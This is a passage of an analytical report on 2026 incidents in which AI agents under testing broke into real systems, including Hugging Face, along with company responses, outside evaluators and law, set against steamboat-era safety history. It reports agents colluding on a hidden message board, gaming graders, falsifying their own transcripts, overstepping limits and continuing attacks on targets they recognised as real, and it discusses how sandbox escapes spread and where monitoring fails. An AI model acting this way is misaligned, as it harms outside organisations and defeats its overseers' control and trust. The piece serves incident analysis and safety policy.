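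By 8 July the agents had a new message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, which describes a later lawsuit, says Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. The agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research network. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products, and there are no reports of anyone being hurt.

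OpenAI took a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its agents' role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

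In August, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked, not to get the test answers, as it had first seemed. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier, but they expected the marking program to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the program did not check for this, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

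The two explanations lead to different remedies. If agents want an answer key, a developer can hide the key better. If the investigators are right, it matters more that agents had impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

### Anthropic's breaches and other cases

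OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported six runs in which the company's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All six took place in or around a test environment belonging to Irregular, a firm that builds and runs security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

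In the most serious case, the exercise featured a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In its written reasoning, the model identified the target as real, but it continued. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an unreleased model broke into a company's application and stopped once it identified the target as real.

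Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That judgment is fair for the open internet connection, which no model created. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7's behavior, because better-configured machines would have prevented the break-in without changing how the model responds when it finds a real target. Anthropic also sees some sign that newer models behave better, but warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

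Meta later said that its models had also broken into real systems during testing. Google had a similar case, and both companies' cases involved Irregular.

In another incident, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on 18 June through a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then announced a forensic investigation into whether the agent had affected other government systems, according to Denar.mk's *Повеќе од 1.200 AI агенти создадоа тајна соба за разговор*.

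More cases emerged in the autumn. MacDonald's (2026) *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes how OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum only after Reuters reported it. The company then set up a disclosure framework and published six reports in September. Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* covers four more reports from October, two of them on incidents that OpenAI rated "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed for months. In November, OpenAI reported that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* notes that the agent never ran them.

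### Causes that older industries would recognise

Much of this would look familiar to someone who investigates industrial accidents.

| Cause | AI incidents of 2026 | Older example |
|---|---|---|
| People misjudge the state of the system | Anthropic believed its test machines were offline | A light at Three Mile Island suggested that an open valve had shut |
| Several users share one weak point | Three developers had incidents involving the same testing firm | One faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024 |
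| A warning doesn't reach the right people | OpenAI's team saw the notes in May, but the leaders handling the July crash missed their meaning | United's warning about a mountain never reached TWA |
| Work continues despite a warning | OpenAI kept testing after the alert of 27 June | NASA launched *Challenger* although engineers at its booster contractor had objected |

The shared contractor is a possible source of common-cause failure. A developer that hires an outside testing firm expects an independent check, but an error in how that firm connects its machines can affect several developers at once. Anthropic accepts that either company could have prevented its incidents by checking the connections beforehand or watching the tests as they ran.

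It's less clear that pressure to continue caused OpenAI's mistake. The staff on duty in June judged that the test did not need to stop, and the published accounts don't show whether they were worried about a deadline. California's attorney general blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, but he has yet to prove this in court.

OpenAI found better evidence of misplaced incentives in its training. Some agents had received rewards after using forbidden methods, which made them more likely to do so again. Similarly, steamboat captains who weighted down a safety valve reached the next town sooner, which encouraged them to repeat the practice.

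Late reporting was also common:

| Incident | When it happened | When those affected heard from the developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 21 July | 8 to 10 days |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | 27 July | Over 12 weeks for the earliest |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 12 weeks |

Some of this delay arises because both the victim and the developer can fail to notice a computer break-in, whereas everyone nearby knows when a boiler explodes. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions. Any count of AI incidents therefore probably misses more cases than the old explosion records did.

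### Agents that work together

Unlike boilers, AI agents can share information and act together to cause harm. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents divided up the work. One assigned hundreds of jobs, and others recruited agents that were running out of time and urged them to risk failing their own tasks to help the group. Another agent wrote that it should not harm real systems and paused, then went ahead after a fellow agent messaged it "GO". Some agents refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in.

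People also cheat together. In 2014, the US Air Force found that officers at a nuclear missile base had been texting one another the answers to their proficiency tests. Safety managers have seen collusion before, but not at this speed and scale. More than 50 agents had joined the board within hours of the first message.

Communication also undermines the usual way of calculating risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. If they are truly isolated, one will escape on average. If the first to find a way out can tell all the others, the chance that every agent escapes is:

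1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The average number of escapes rises from 1 to about 630, although no agent has become better at finding a way out. This is an upper limit, because not all real agents would hear about the discovery or use it. But it shows why a test of one agent in one sandbox is weak evidence about thousands of agents running side by side.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In the cases they saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic grading, not people. But investigators rely on those records, so developers need to keep copies that agents can't reach.

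Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

### Limits of the evidence

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. OpenAI invited the outside investigators, who worked on its premises for six days in total and took no payment from it. It gave them more than a thousand transcripts, but they focused mostly on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators say the report notes any removal of information important to their conclusions.

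Their remit also left out OpenAI's own investigation, its planned remedies and the earlier incidents in training. They were therefore better able to explain what the agents did than why OpenAI had not stopped them. A safety board investigating a plane crash would examine the airline's decisions as well as the aircraft, and the airline would not choose which dates the investigation covered.

The available totals are hard to compare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI and employs two of the investigators, has documented 44 incidents at major developers, according to The Decoder. California says that OpenAI alone reported losing control of its agents more than 80 times. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these reports are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. A company that searches its records thoroughly will also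 look worse than one that doesn't.

Unusually, Anthropic published a measure of exposure. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six used the same exercise and hit the same organisation, so the figure mostly reflects one mistake in setting up a test. It can't predict the rate for another company or test.

Most of the known cases arose in testing, when developers switch off many safeguards to see what a model can do, so these cases may exaggerate the danger from products in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. It also says that its current monitoring system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, OpenAI improved that system by studying this incident, so a fairer test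 would use an incident that the system's designers had never seen.

But testing is part of what a developer does, and in these cases the harm fell on people outside the company.

### Pauses and withdrawn models

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists a temporary halt in training among the company's responses.

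OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training again reached an outside service, OpenAI said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authority in internal tests.

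These are acts of safety management in the ordinary sense, and they were costly. The clearest example is shelving a finished product, where the company gave up sales over a hazard that had not yet harmed a customer. OpenAI also made its procedures more specific. For the most severe alerts, staff should now stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the alert had counted as severe under that rule, the people on duty on 27 June would have needed a reason to continue rather than a reason to stop.

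But a few months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had weakened its own commitment to pause. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As with the Staffordshire potters, a careful company fears losing business to less careful competitors.

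The old pledge mattered most when keeping it would mean stopping development while a rival caught up. The summer pauses stopped only some tests for a few weeks, which is a far smaller sacrifice, so they don't show that the pledge was unnecessary.

### Embedded evaluators

In a 12 September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. No incident so far has come close to that.

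He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Using independent evaluators resembles the nuclear industry's peer reviews, except that the evaluators come from outside organisations instead of rival companies.

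There are good reasons to give outside evaluators access early in a model's development. They have usually tested models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The model that led the attack was never meant for release, so no pre-release test would have covered it. The dates support Apollo's conclusion, though Apollo has an interest in it because it hopes to do embedded evaluations itself.

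A small trial at OpenAI also suggests that outside reviewers can find weaknesses a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks in July and August. They found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards. The reviewers had not verified the fixes, and they agreed to publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report.

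By late November, both companies had made longer arrangements:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff, plus other organisations with less access | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, but without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Whatever OpenAI agrees each assessment needs, such as unreleased models, training data and source code |
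| Publication | METR needs no approval and can publicly question any redactions | Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect them |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises OpenAI's choice of partners but concludes the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

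The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says six people can't audit a frontier AI company, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The evaluators also have less power than bank examiners, who work for a government. METR can tell the public that a risk is serious, but it can't order Anthropic to stop.

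### The legal position

On 29 September, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Since August 2026, the European Union has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models. Its AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. But the act generally exempts research and testing before a company puts a model on the market, and most of the 2026 incidents happened at that stage.

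Illinois has also passed a law on audits of AI developers, and California added further AI laws in September 2026. An earlier Californian law, in force since January, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Its clause on loss of control applies only where someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developers in ways that show a greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody could fall outside both clauses. Steamboat law did not have this gap, because any burst boiler was plainly an accident.

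California has also used older, more general laws. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming that the company had misled the public about safety and that its testing was a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court had ruled on the claims by late November.

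The state wants penalties of up to \$2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 reported cases as one violation, each defendant would owe up to \$200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count violations differently. More importantly, the state wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from its alleged misconduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

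### Comparing the response with the steamboat years

AI companies have reacted sooner than boiler makers and steamboat owners did. The Franklin Institute published its findings about six years after the *Helen McGregor* explosion, while OpenAI and the outside investigators published theirs about six weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI shelved a model and Anthropic opened its offices to outsiders before any of these incidents had killed anyone, whereas steamboat owners were still opposing regulation after hundreds of deaths.

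Unlike the steamboat owners, the companies also had two centuries of other industries' accidents to learn from, and their agents left detailed written records. They were lucky that the attack hit a website for software developers, since an attack on a hospital could have done far more harm, and they may not be as lucky next time. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning that might be the last.

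The case against relying on the companies is that almost everything they have done is voluntary. OpenAI decided when its pauses began and ended. Both companies choose their evaluators, much as steamboat owners paid their inspectors under the 1838 act. METR avoided the worst of that problem by refusing payment for its August investigation, but a company can still decline to renew an evaluator's access. Anthropic's policy change in February shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise that nobody else can enforce. Developers can also decline to make any promises, as most of Manchester's boiler users declined the voluntary inspections that engineers offered them.

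The second case is more convincing about what will last. Fast voluntary action reduces harm now, but companies have the most reason to abandon it when competition is fiercest, which may also be when the risk is greatest. Still, enforcement works only if inspectors have something to measure, as the 1838 act showed.

No one has a test for alignment equivalent to the pressure test, but judging by the incidents of 2026, an inspector could already measure some aspects of safety. These include the share of test runs that a monitoring system covers, which was zero for the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, and the time between an incident and the first call to the people it affected. An inspector could also stage a harmless escape without warning and time how long staff take to stop it, with OpenAI's own 30 minutes as a starting point for the limit.
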